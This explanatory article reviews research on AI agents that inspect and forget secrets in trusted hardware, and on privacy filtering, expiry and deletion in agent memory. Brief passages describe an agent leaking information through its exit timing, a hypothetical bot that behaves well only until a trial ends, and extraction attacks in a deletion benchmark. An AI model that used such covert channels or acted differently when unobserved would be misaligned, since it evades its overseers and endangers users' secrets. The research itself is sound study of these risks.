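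Patents and confidentiality agreements solve only part of the problem. Arrow pointed out that the boundaries of an idea are hard to define in law and that any productive use of information reveals some of it. A buyer who cannot inspect a method may pay the average past value of similar information, which is too little for a good method and too much for a bad one. Some sellers never make an offer. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never formed, possibly because the founders feared imitation.

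If the company could inspect the method and then lose all knowledge of it unless it paid, the chemist would have no reason to hide anything. People cannot make that promise, because an engineer who has understood the method can't choose to forget it, and the chemist couldn't check anyway. If a language model with frozen weights inspects the method instead, clearing its context window and any attached storage leaves the same model without the method. But the company could still have kept a copy, so the chemist can rely on the promise only if the company doesn't control the deletion.

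*Raziel* (2018), a design for private contracts on blockchains, proposed a technical solution to the paradox before *NDAI* did. It suggested secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute a result from private data without revealing the data, so the buyer could value the information without seeing it. *NDAI* objects to methods that prove only selected facts about an invention, because they can leave out something that an agent would notice if it saw the whole product. In its example, a buyer who wants a forklift pays for an elephant after receiving proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel.

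### Two agents in a sealed machine

In *NDAI*'s model, the chemist's method is worth ω if the company invests in it and α0·ω if the chemist develops it alone, with α0 between 0 and 1. Once the chemist discloses the method, the company gains ω − P if it pays a price P and ω if it takes the method without paying, so it does better by not paying at any positive price. The chemist foresees this and discloses nothing, which leaves the chemist with α0·ω and the company with nothing.

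Stephenson and colleagues then let each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs code in isolation from the machine's owner and can show which code is running. If either side refuses, they return to the situation without disclosure. The company gives its agent a maximum budget, and the chemist gives their agent the method. The chemist's agent reveals the method to the company's agent, and the two bargain. If both accept, the environment releases the method to the company and the payment to the chemist. If either agent exits, or an agreed time runs out, the environment deletes the session.

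The model assumes that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal:

maximise (u_S − α0·ω) · u_B, where u_S + u_B = ω

Here u_S is what the seller receives and u_B what the buyer receives. The deal creates a gain of (1 − α0)·ω, and the product is largest when the two sides share this gain equally. The seller therefore gets α0·ω + (1 − α0)·ω/2, which is a share of

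θ = (1 + α0)/2

With α0 = 0.4, the chemist's share is 0.7. If the method is worth 1 million euros with the company's investment and 400,000 without it, the chemist receives 700,000 and the company gains 300,000, so both do better than without a deal.

Stephenson and colleagues argue that the budget limits how much a buyer can lose when agents make mistakes. It does, but by their calculation the buyer can still lose money on average. The seller's agent rejects any offer below θω, so if the buyer's agent aims for exactly that amount and is as likely to err downwards as upwards, half of all deals fail. When the errors are spread evenly up to 2θ in either direction, the buyer's average gain is (6 − 11θ)/24, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. That gain is negative when θ exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. The chemist's share is 0.7, so the company would lose money on average. Errors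 that large would suggest a very poor agent, though, and if the errors were small, the company could tell its agent to bid slightly high.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

People have broken into such hardware before, so the model divides the secret among machines run by several providers. Any k providers can reconstruct the secret together, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. The protection depends on whether k providers would profit from colluding.

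Let p be the probability that someone detects a single provider's breach. If detections are independent, all k breaches go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one comes to light with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Colluders who escape detection share the secret's value, so each gains ω/k. If someone catches them, each pays a penalty C in fines and lost business. Collusion does not pay as long as

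(1 − p)^k · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) · C

Multiplying by k and dividing by (1 − p)^k gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

Φ = kC · (1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k

With k = 3 and p = 0.5, all three breaches go unnoticed one time in eight. The fraction is then (7/8)/(1/8) = 7, so Φ = 21C. A penalty of 100 million euros per provider would protect a secret worth up to 2.1 billion euros.

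The result depends heavily on p, which Stephenson and colleagues set at only 0.005 in their own estimate. They also assume that a conspiracy is easier to detect than separate breaches, which raises the exponent from 3 to 9, but the chance of detection is still only 4.4%. Φ then falls to about 0.14C. They set C at $7.5 billion, assuming detection would destroy the provider's entire confidential computing business, which gives a limit of about $1 billion. Without the conspiracy assumption, the limit would be about $340 million.

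Even that may be too generous. C is a loss to a company, and an employee who steals a share for personal profit doesn't bear most of it. One breach may also expose every secret on the machines, and ω would then have to include them all. In the model, the seller of a secret worth more than Φ discloses only a part worth Φ, but the chemist's method may fit in one sentence, which would be hard to disclose in part.

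### Forgetting in game theory

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives a more general account of what a promise to forget does. Game theorists draw a game as a tree in which each branch is a possible move. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. In poker, for example, points that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to the same information set. A player has perfect recall if any two points in the same set follow the same sequence of that player's observations and actions. Forgetting merges information sets that used to be separate, so the player can tell fewer points apart.

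The paper adds this to a game with an imaginary "pill X", which a player may take once. The pill leaves the payoffs unchanged. It doesn't let the player tell apart any points in the game that they couldn't tell apart without it, and what the player forgets doesn't come back. The player remembers having taken the pill. The other players see it happen, which is essential because forgetting in secret would not change how they behave.

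In the information-market case, a seller knows which of four states the world is in, and a buyer must choose between actions A and B. A is best in the first state and B in the second. The choice makes no difference to the buyer in the other two, although someone else might pay to know which of those two is real. After inspecting the information, the buyer can distinguish all four states. If it refuses to buy and takes the pill, it can no longer tell apart the states it has forgotten, so the seller still has something to sell.

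The timing of payment matters too. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an American agent who offers the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through an intermediary before it checks the list. If it rejects the list, it gets its money back only after taking the pill. It can also require the seller to take the pill after a sale, so that he can't sell the same list again.

Forgetting can also help in ordinary haggling. A tourist values a carpet at 12,000 dollars and offers 4,000, while the vendor values it at 2,000 and asks for 10,000. Each suspects, with probability π, that the other is too stubborn ever to give in. In the standard equilibrium both pretend to be stubborn and give in at a random time, at the latest after

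T = −3·ln(π)/β

where β is the rate at which waiting reduces the value of a deal. With π = 5% and β = 10% a day, the standoff can last 90 days. Neither can expect more than 2,000 dollars from it, which is what each would get by giving in immediately.

If the vendor sees the tourist take the pill, holding out no longer works, because the tourist won't remember how long the vendor has waited. A vendor who was only pretending to be stubborn accepts 4,000 dollars at once. The tourist gains 8,000 dollars and the vendor still gains 2,000. But a tourist facing a truly stubborn vendor would wait forever, and so might two bargainers who had both taken the pill.

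Forgetting someone can leave them worse off. In another example in *Conditional Recall*, from Wei Dai, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days without knowing what the product is worth to him. Any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A pharmacist who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 on the second if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. The customer therefore hides his interest by not buying on the first day unless the product is worth at least 0.6 to him, and the pharmacist earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average, but the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

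### What forgetting costs

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the opposite effect. It defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. In one example, a player must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half to win a payoff of 1. A player who remembers always wins. A player whose memory resets after each round can do no better than toss a coin each time, and wins with probability 2^(−n), or 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds. The value of recall in this game is therefore 2^n, which grows without limit as rounds are added.

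Remembering can't hurt a player who has no opponents and plays optimally, because it can ignore what it remembers. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that the same holds for free information in general, but not once several parties interact. Berker and colleagues show how memory can then hurt everyone. Alice considers giving money to an investment bot after a free trial. If the bot can tell when the trial has ended, it will behave well until then and steal the money afterwards, so Alice doesn't invest. If it can't tell, stealing might get it caught during the trial, so it behaves well throughout, and both gain. In such cases forgetting helps only because it changes what somebody else does. An agent that forgets when nobody can observe it gives up information for no benefit.

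Forgetful players can also disagree with their own plans. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, who passes identical motorway exits and can't remember how many he has already passed. In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use, leaving at the third exit is worth 10, driving past all three is worth 1, and leaving earlier is worth nothing. A driver who can count gets 10. The forgetful driver has to use the same probability c of continuing at every exit, so he can expect

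U(c) = c³ + 10c²(1 − c)

This is highest at c = 20/27, or about 0.74, where it is worth 1.83.

But suppose the driver reconsiders at an exit. Under his plan, there is a 24% chance that he is at the third exit, where he should certainly leave. If he weighs the three exits by their probabilities and chooses a new probability of continuing for the rest of the journey, he will choose only 45%. A driver who reasons this way from the start can expect just 1.20. The conflict disappears if he asks only whether to change his choice at this one exit while keeping to the plan at the others, which is the test Tewolde and colleagues use. An agent that forgets therefore needs a fixed plan and a sound rule for when to depart from it.

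Finding the best plan is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues ran a commercial solver on 61 problems with imperfect recall, and it finished on only 28% of them. One group of problems resembles a search for blood donors in which the agent must forget every unsuitable candidate it has examined, so it may examine the same person again. A seller could exploit such forgetting by repeatedly offering a document the buyer has already rejected until the buyer accepts it by mistake. A market could prevent this by keeping a list of rejected offers outside the buyer's memory.

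Other people can use an agent's forgetting for their own purposes. Tewolde and colleagues model testers who run an agent in simulations that it can't distinguish from real use. An agent that would prefer to misbehave then has a reason to behave well in both settings. This works only if the agent forgets whether anyone has already tested it. The same technique would let a dishonest operator repeat a negotiation with an agent many times, learning more each time about what it will accept.

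*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that letting buyers inspect information and then forget it doesn't fully protect them. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises this to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. If the seller's reward depends on how much more useful the forecast looks to the buyer, the seller earns twice as much by leaving out the second fact.

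They propose letting the buyer's agent return to the market for information about the offers it is considering. What the agent forgets along the way can change its decision. In their example, an agent learns that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy, and that boiling legumes removes the toxins. If it used the fact about boiling only to judge the other offers and then forgot it, it would choose the rice. Under the protocol they recommend, the agent keeps all the information it has bought until it makes its final decision, and forgets only what it declined.

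### When the decision gives the secret away

A company that refuses the chemist's method can't quite meet the counterfactual standard, because it knows that it refused. In the four-state example, a buyer that would have paid in the first two states can infer from its refusal that the real state is one of the other two. The seller loses little, because the value lies in knowing which of those two it is. With only three states, the buyer could infer from its refusal that the real state is the third.

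The chemist also has to tell the company something before the agents can meet. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely knowing something is possible can be valuable. During the Second World War, an announcement that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. Their objection is to methods that prove facts about an invention, but it applies equally to an invitation to inspect one.

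An agent could also send information out deliberately. The environment outputs only whether there is a deal, but if the company's agent can choose any of 1,024 moments to exit, the timing can carry ten bits of information about the method. Releasing every result at the same fixed time would close this channel.

If the agent bought shares or wrote to a supplier while inspecting the method, the chemist has lost some of the secret even if the agent later forgets the method. The arrangement in *NDAI* avoids this because nothing leaves the environment before both sides agree. An ordinary agent with a browser and an email account can't credibly make the same promise. Once the company has bought the method and starts building plants, Arrow's observation applies again, and competitors can learn from what they see.

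### Attempts to build such a market

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built parts of this in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, which simulated a market where selling agents offered passages from 725 research papers. Buying agents had questions to answer and a limited budget. They could read each passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the simulator erased the passages they declined. GPT-4 was 17% more likely to buy only the passage known to answer the question when it could inspect passages than when it saw only paper and section titles. The increase was 18% for Llama 2 and about 5% for GPT-3.5. Without inspection, Llama 2's answers stopped improving after it had spent about 50 simulated dollars.

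This is good evidence that inspection helps buyers, although the models are now old. It does not test sellers' trust, because the researchers controlled both sides and the papers were already public. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have since built a working server where people can post questions, sell answers and let a language model inspect the offers, but they report no results from real trading.

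Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested the seller's side of *NDAI*. Ten models acted as agents for the sellers of ten inventions, and another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. There were 2,000 runs in all. The agents received different evidence about whether they were in a trusted execution environment:

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
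|---|---|
| It is not in a trusted execution environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one, according to the prompt alone | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and a check of the hardware passed | 0.468 |
| It is supposedly in one, but the check failed | 0.091 |

In theory, a seller's agent should disclose everything once the check passes, but the agents disclosed less than half. Adding the check to the unsupported claim in the prompt barely increased disclosure on average, though results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the check passed, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed.

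Neither the hardware nor the check was real, and each score covers a single reply, so an agent might have disclosed more later in the negotiation. But Bottazzi and Park had seen a similar problem in the board game Diplomacy. They expected models to form more alliances when negotiations would stay secret unless they led to a pact, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

This weakness looks easier to fix than the hardware. Ordinary software can verify the check and hand over the invention only if it passes, so the seller's agent doesn't need to judge whether the environment is safe. People also seem willing to let agents bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which about seventy people authorized Claude agents to negotiate for them. But no seller in these experiments has risked a valuable secret by relying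 on a buyer's agent to forget it.

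## Limiting what an agent stores and for how long

A personal agent's provider has to decide piece by piece what to keep, because the user wants the agent to remember most of what it learns. Deleting the whole session, which is how a sealed machine can forget an inventor's secret, would erase too much. The easiest time to decide is before a fact enters persistent memory, when no stored summary, embedding or skill contains it yet.

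### A filter at the moment of writing

A write filter is a program that reads a user's message before anything reaches the agent's memory. Suppose the user writes, "Please send the oak desk to 14 Alder Street. My bank has texted me the code 402913 to confirm the payment." The filter splits this message into three facts: the user likes oak, the user lives at 14 Alder Street, and the bank sent this code. It then judges how sensitive each fact is and either stores the fact, stores it with the sensitive part replaced by a placeholder, or drops the fact.

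*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts information into four levels of sensitivity. Level 1 covers ordinary tastes and habits, which the filter leaves alone. Level 2 covers anything that can identify or trace a person, such as a name or a detailed home address. Level 3 covers information whose leak would do serious harm, such as medical and financial records, and level 4 covers anything a thief could use at once, such as passwords and verification codes. Users choose the level at which protection starts. For the desk order, a sensible policy would store the taste for oak, replace the address with a placeholder and drop the code, which is useless to the user an hour later.

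*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a suite of tests for agent memory, checks whether a filter keeps facts it should drop and whether it drops facts it should keep. It has 96 one-sentence facts in twelve categories, and twelve policies, such as "Do not retain the user's health information," that each forbid one category. The suite tests every fact under every policy, so each fact is forbidden under one policy and permitted under the other eleven. A filter that drops anything that looks sensitive does badly, because it also drops permitted facts, such as a medication schedule that the user wanted the agent to keep. The score is the average of the share of forbidden facts that stay out of memory and the share of permitted facts that the memory can still return. A memory that stores everything or nothing scores 50%.

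The filter that Goel and colleagues supply with these tests either stores or drops each entry whole. If it received the desk order as a single entry, it would have to store the bank code with the address or drop both, so splitting the text into entries matters as much as deciding which entries to store.

### Placeholders

Dropping the address would force the user to type it again for every order. In Chen and colleagues' design, a small language model on the user's own device finds the address, replaces it with a label such as ADDRESS_1 and records the pair in a local database. The cloud receives only "Please send the oak desk to ADDRESS_1" and builds its summaries and embeddings from that. When a reply containing ADDRESS_1 comes back, the device looks up the original and restores it, so the user reads an ordinary sentence. In symbols,

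X_safe = F_san(X)

Y_safe = C(X_safe, M_safe)

Y = F_res(Y_safe)

where X is the user's message, F_san replaces the private values, C is the agent in the cloud, M_safe is its memory and F_res restores the values. The aim is to minimise the chance that an attacker who sees X_safe, Y_safe and M_safe can recover any private value, while usefulness falls by no more than a set amount.

To measure the loss of usefulness, Chen and colleagues asked three existing memory systems 615 questions about synthetic users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

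| Memory system | No protection | Asterisks | Placeholder without a type | Placeholder with a type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| Memobase | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 37.9 |

The asterisks look worse than they should because the original values are never restored, so the agent can't answer a question that asks for one of them. Comparing the two kinds of placeholder is fairer, and shows that scores are four to five percentage points higher when the placeholder sent to the cloud includes the type of value it replaces, such as an address. Across these questions and a second benchmark, typed placeholders lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

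That small loss of accuracy depends on the detector. Chen and colleagues' best one reached about 87% precision and recall on their own benchmark, and about 95% for both on the other, whose conversations contain far fewer private details. Flagging harmless text lowers precision, missing private text lowers recall, and giving private text the wrong label lowers both, so 87% recall doesn't mean that 13% of the private details got through. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, at 65% precision and 78% recall, Mem0's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 32.2%. The specialised detector is small enough to run on a phone. It took about two seconds per message on the harder benchmark, but Chen and colleagues timed it on a data-centre processor, so a phone would probably be slower.

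A thief who copies the cloud memory gets the label ADDRESS_1 instead of the address. The user can also make every cloud copy of the label useless by deleting one row on the device, although losing the device without a backup has the same effect. But the courier needs the real address, so software on the device has to fill in the order form, and an agent in the cloud can't search for a pharmacy near ADDRESS_1.

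*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps the exact values out of reach of its search function. The searchable part holds a vaguer version of each value, such as an income range or the last digits of an account number, and a key links it to the exact value in a protected store. A language model decides whether each request needs private information. If it does, the system asks the user for consent and restores only the values the task requires.

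In tests with 100 synthetic users, the filter caught 99.2% of the private items, and 96.5% of what it flagged was private. When a task needed only the user's preferences, 0.33% of replies contained an exact private value, compared with 16% when the model read the whole conversation history. The system never asked for consent without a reason, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have.

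Wang and colleagues measured usefulness by having a judge model compare pairs of replies. On tasks where the agent could use whatever it needed, their system completed the task at least as well as three other memory systems in 77% to 96% of comparisons. It did at least as well as a model that read the full history in 45% to 71% of comparisons. With one of the four models tested, reading the full history gave better results more than half the time. Their system used 26% to 31% of the tokens that the full history required, slightly more than the other memory systems used.

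The privacy test checked only for exact values, so a reply that revealed the user's street without the house number might have passed. The protected store also still contains the exact values.

### Telling agents to be discreet

Instead of using a filter, a provider could instruct the agent to keep private facts out of memory. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions in simulated workplaces where several people share a system of agents. Each of the 265 scenarios includes a task and a set of facts, and each fact is labeled by whether the task calls for it and which colleagues may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the agents need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

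In one experiment on 36 of the scenarios, each agent had a private memory and could also read and write a shared one. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and received no privacy instruction, a privacy instruction, or a stricter one.

| How the agents communicate | Privacy instruction | Facts exposed to the wrong people in shared memory | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a coordinator | None | 54.1% | 93.2% |
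| Through a coordinator | Strictest | 39.6% | 63.2% |
| Directly | None | 49.8% | 92.6% |
| Directly | Strictest | 35.4% | 64.3% |

The strictest instruction prevented a little over a quarter of the exposures, but the agents also lost nearly a third of the facts they needed. Gupta and colleagues counted a fact as exposed if it leaked in any of three runs, so a single run would expose fewer facts. The agents could have completed every task without leaking anything, so they didn't need to lose those facts to prevent leaks.

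Another result suggests why. A single agent with access to everything passed on only 0.2% of the personal facts unrelated to its task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed and 42.9% of the facts that merely looked relevant. The model could recognise unrelated facts, but it often failed at the splitting step, such as separating "busy from 10 to 11" from "medical appointment".

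Removing the shared memory reduced leaks more than the instruction did. With a coordinator and the strictest instruction, people could see 34.8% of the facts meant to be hidden from them when the agents had only a shared memory, and 10.1% when the agents had only private memories. But with private memories, the agents gathered 54.3% of the facts they needed, down from 66.4%.

Gupta and colleagues also tried separate programs that clean an agent's output, and report that these cut a single agent's rate of inappropriate disclosure from 24.8% to about 6%. The programs may account for little of this drop. The runs with them used high reasoning effort on a sample of the scenarios. On another sample, the same model at high effort had a rate of 6.5% with the strictest instruction and no cleaning program.

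### Expiry and eviction

Even a good filter lets through facts that later become useless. The simplest remedy is to give stored facts a fixed lifetime, like the time-to-live setting in Microsoft's service for building agents. Users can understand a fixed lifetime and auditors can check it, but the provider must choose a suitable one for each kind of information.

Under decay, an entry's value fades exponentially, as the door code's did in the retention rule for a single fact, but the clock restarts whenever the agent uses the entry. A common shortcut is to delete the entry that has gone unused the longest. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, argues that this shortcut is optimal when usefulness fades exponentially, but that is true only if all entries start with the same value. Suppose the fading rate λ is 0.05 a day. An allergy that started at 10 and was last used 30 days ago is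 still worth 2.2, while yesterday's lunch order, which started at 1, is worth 0.95, yet the shortcut deletes the allergy first. Decay is also a poor privacy rule, because an agent that keeps retrieving the address of someone in hiding keeps restarting that entry's clock.

Many memories have a size limit instead and delete entries only when they exceed it. Alqithami's design ranks each entry by

score = (U − k·s)/w

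where U is the estimated usefulness, s is the sensitivity from 0 to 1, w is the length in tokens and k is the weight that the provider gives to privacy. The lowest score goes first. Suppose a door code has U = 0.6 and s = 0.9, a taste for oak has U = 0.3 and s = 0, and both take up 10 tokens. With k = 0, the code scores 0.06 and the taste for oak 0.03, so the memory deletes the taste for oak. With k = 0.5, the code's score drops to 0.015 and the code goes first.

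The formula ranks secrets badly when sensitivity outweighs usefulness. If U − k·s is −0.2, a 10-token secret scores −0.02 and a 100-token one scores −0.002, so the memory keeps the longer one. A size limit also deletes nothing until the store is full. The door code could stay for years in a half-empty store, which is why Alqithami's design adds time limits.

Alqithami compared ways of choosing what to delete in 300 simulated runs, with memory limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The overall score weighted coherent conversation and completed goals at 25% each, correct references to people at 20%, and privacy and low cost at 15% each. Of the five methods in the results table, deleting entries at random scored highest, at 0.635, and a hybrid method that combines age, summaries, importance and sensitivity scored lowest, at 0.589. The abstract, however, names the hybrid method as the best, with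 a score of about 0.911.

Random deletion had the highest score despite completing only 7.8% of the goals, weighted by difficulty. Two parts of the score made this possible. One measures whether references to people are correct, but it counts only the references the agent makes, so an agent that mentions one colleague correctly and ignores the other fourteen gets full marks. Four of the five methods scored 0.999 or higher on this part. The other part rewards low cost, which favors methods that do little work, and it accounts for about two thirds of random deletion's lead over the hybrid.

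In Alqithami's published averages, random deletion beat the hybrid and another importance-based method on coherence, goals, references and cost. It trailed them only on privacy, where the differences between methods were not statistically significant, so only a much heavier weight on privacy could put either method ahead of random deletion. Alqithami reports that both methods rank higher when the score gives more weight to goals and less to cost, but the averages don't support this.

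The experiment is probably weak evidence about which entries an agent should delete. Every method completed less than 8% of the goals, and a sixteenfold increase in memory made no significant difference to any of the five measures, so the agents' success can hardly have depended on what they remembered. *TraceRetain* (2026) also found that retention policies performed almost equally on tasks without added distractors. A deletion rule can show a benefit only when the store contains many entries that interfere with the task.

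### Storing less and revealing less

Unlike a filter or an expiry date, a check at retrieval controls what the agent sees without reducing what the memory contains. Goel and colleagues built such a check, in which a language model compares each entry that a search returns with a written policy and the current request, then passes it on or withholds it. In their test, an agent writes a message to someone else using a memory that contains both suitable and unsuitable facts for that recipient. The check cut the share of tasks with a leak from 57.61% to 31.82%.

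It also made the messages less helpful. Goel and colleagues measure helpfulness alongside leaks because an agent that refuses to write anything leaks nothing. They separately report how many messages are both helpful and free of leaks.

The withheld facts stayed in the store throughout, so this is non-use and gives no protection against a thief who copies the database.

A retrieval check does have one advantage over a write filter, because it runs when the recipient is known. Whether a diagnosis may go into a message depends on who will read the message, and nobody can tell that when the user first mentions the diagnosis. A provider could therefore use the write filter for facts with no legitimate later use, such as the bank code, and leave facts like the diagnosis to the retrieval check.

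Goel and colleagues argue that both controls belong in the memory system, not in the agent doing the task, because that agent will use whatever helps it finish. The shared workplace results support this argument, since agents with strict instructions still put private details where colleagues could read them.

### Harmless facts that add up

Both controls usually judge one entry at a time, and a secret can be spread over several. Imagine a city of 200,000 adults and an agent whose memory contains three notes about a user in hiding. She uses the Mill Lane tram stop, as do 1 in 100 adults. Her window faces a primary school, which is true of 1 in 50. She works nights as a nurse, like 1 in 100. Taken alone, the notes fit 2,000, 4,000 and 2,000 people, so a filter that admits any fact shared by at least 1,000 people admits all three. If the three facts are independent of one another, the number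 of people they fit together is

200,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.4

so the user is probably the only one. The memory has never held her address, but anyone who reads the notes can find her.

A filter could instead compare each new fact with everything already in the memory and refuse it if the combination would fit too few people. In this example it would refuse the second note, since the first two together fit only 40 people. The agent would then lose the fact the user mentioned later, even if it was the more useful one. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly with the size of the memory, and 1,000 entries contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The filter also can't account for what an attacker knows from elsewhere, such as from a staff photograph on the hospital's website.

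Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by treating details such as a person's employer as level 2 information, because such details are easy to link even if each reveals little. This rule would replace the hospital's name with a placeholder but probably keep the tram stop. Using vaguer versions of private values doesn't solve the problem either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may still identify someone.

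### What filtering costs

A filter has to read a secret to reject it. If the filter runs on the provider's servers, a secret such as a bank code has already passed through a model's context window and key-value cache, and perhaps into a log, before the filter keeps it out of persistent memory. Running the filter on the user's device avoids this, but the filter then has to be a small model. The provider also has to be careful with the filter's records, because a log of rejected entries would be a list of the user's secrets.

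Filters also make mistakes in both directions, and the right balance depends on what happens to a flagged fact. Let p be the probability that a fact is a secret, L the loss from storing a secret, and b the loss from dropping a harmless fact. Storing the fact has an expected cost of pL and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)b, so the filter should drop it when

p > b/(b + L)

If storing a secret is 20 times as bad as losing a harmless fact, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Replacing a harmless fact with a placeholder does much less harm than deleting it, because the device can restore the value. If the harm falls to a twentieth, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. A filter that uses placeholders can therefore flag far more than one that deletes, as long as the labels still give the cloud the information it needs. At the 99.2% detection rate that Wang and colleagues measured, a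 user who mentions 1,000 private details over a year would still have about eight of them in the searchable memory.

The hardest part is predicting which facts will matter. In the workplace tests, agents that condensed their exchanges into private notes gathered 54.3% of the facts they needed, compared with 58.9% for agents that kept the full exchanges, even though each test covered a single task. A personal agent has to choose what to keep without knowing what task it will later be given. Suppose a user mentions in March that penicillin once gave her a rash, and in October asks the agent to fill in a new dentist's form. A strict health filter would have dropped the remark at once, and a 90-day lifetime would have deleted it in June. The agent could have asked her in March whether to keep it. Goel and colleagues list asking for approval among the duties of a memory system, but none of their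 tests covers it yet.

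## Deleting a memory and everything derived from it

Some facts become dangerous only after the agent has stored them. Suppose the user had the desk delivered to 14 Alder Street in March, and in June she has to hide from a former partner. She writes, "Please don't keep anything about where I live." The system has to recognise this as an instruction to delete, find the address in its memory along with the summaries, skills and replies that came from it, and remove them all. It also has to keep the record that she likes oak, and tell her accurately what it has done. Researchers have found failures at each of these steps.

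### Recognising the request and finding its target

Many memory systems store a forget request as another memory. Xie and colleagues built BEMULA, a benchmark for forgetting on request, and gave six memory systems forget requests as ordinary messages, leaving each system to act on them. Naive RAG stores every message with an embedding and can't delete any, so it stored the request alongside the fact it was supposed to forget. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem merges and updates its entries only offline, which is too late for a request made during the conversation. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a related message arrives, but it can't delete the note.

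Only LangMem and Mem0 can remove a stored fact during a conversation. Deletion is off by default in LangMem, so Xie and colleagues had to enable it. Even then, LangMem can delete only notes that its search returns for the current batch of messages. In Mem0, a language model compares each new message with similar entries and can add, update or delete entries in response, so a request to forget works only if the model issues a deletion.

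Finding the target depends on how the user describes it. BEMULA has 135 forget requests of six types:

| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A routine physical examination in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| A category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in their current home |
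| A period | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| An old value, in favour of a new one | 21 | Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now replaced by Italian ones |

The wording ranges from plain commands to requests that, like the one about Alder Street, avoid words such as "delete" and "forget".

Requests to forget a category or a period were the hardest. Only LangMem and a model that read the whole conversation ever scored above 30% on them. A similarity search can find one physical examination, but the events of June 2024 may share only the date. The search also gets harder as the memory grows. With GPT-5.6-Luna as its language model, LangMem forgot 66.7% of the facts it was asked to forget in the shortest fifth of the conversations and 21.9% in the longest fifth.

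Users also can't ask an agent to delete memories they don't know about. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study in which chatbots had created 96% of the stored memories without being asked.

### A test with paired conversations

A system that never stored the address would appear to have forgotten it. To rule this out, Xie and colleagues made two versions of each conversation, one with the forget requests and one without. In the control version, small talk of similar length replaces each request and the assistant's confirmation, and everything else is identical. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can state the fact in the control version and no longer reveals it after the request.

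BEMULA has 50 of these pairs. Each version contains 746 sessions and 36,900 turns in total, and the longest conversation is about 379,000 tokens. Of the 1,742 questions, 224 check what the system stored in the control version, and another 224 check what it says after the request. Another 150, three for each conversation, are about facts that nobody wanted deleted, and 114 check whether the system can still learn something similar, such as a new address. The remaining 1,030 are attacks that try to extract the deleted fact by asking indirectly, using role play, telling the agent to disregard earlier deletion requests, offering a guess for it to confirm, or having it combine related facts.

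The overall score is

score = √(F · A) · √(K · N)

where F is the share of requested facts forgotten, A the share of attacks resisted, K the share of unrelated facts kept and N the share of new facts learned. A system that wipes its whole memory has K = 0 and scores zero, just like one that forgets nothing.

The pass rate is stricter because a system passes a request only if it correctly answers every question about that request and all three questions about unrelated facts. The table shows percentages for two memory systems and for a model that had the whole transcript in its context window and could only try to follow the instruction to forget.

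| Language model | System | Stored | Forgot | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted attacks | Passed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Whole transcript | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Whole transcript | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 0.7 |
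| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 1.5 |

LangMem had the best result of any system on any model, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems passed none.

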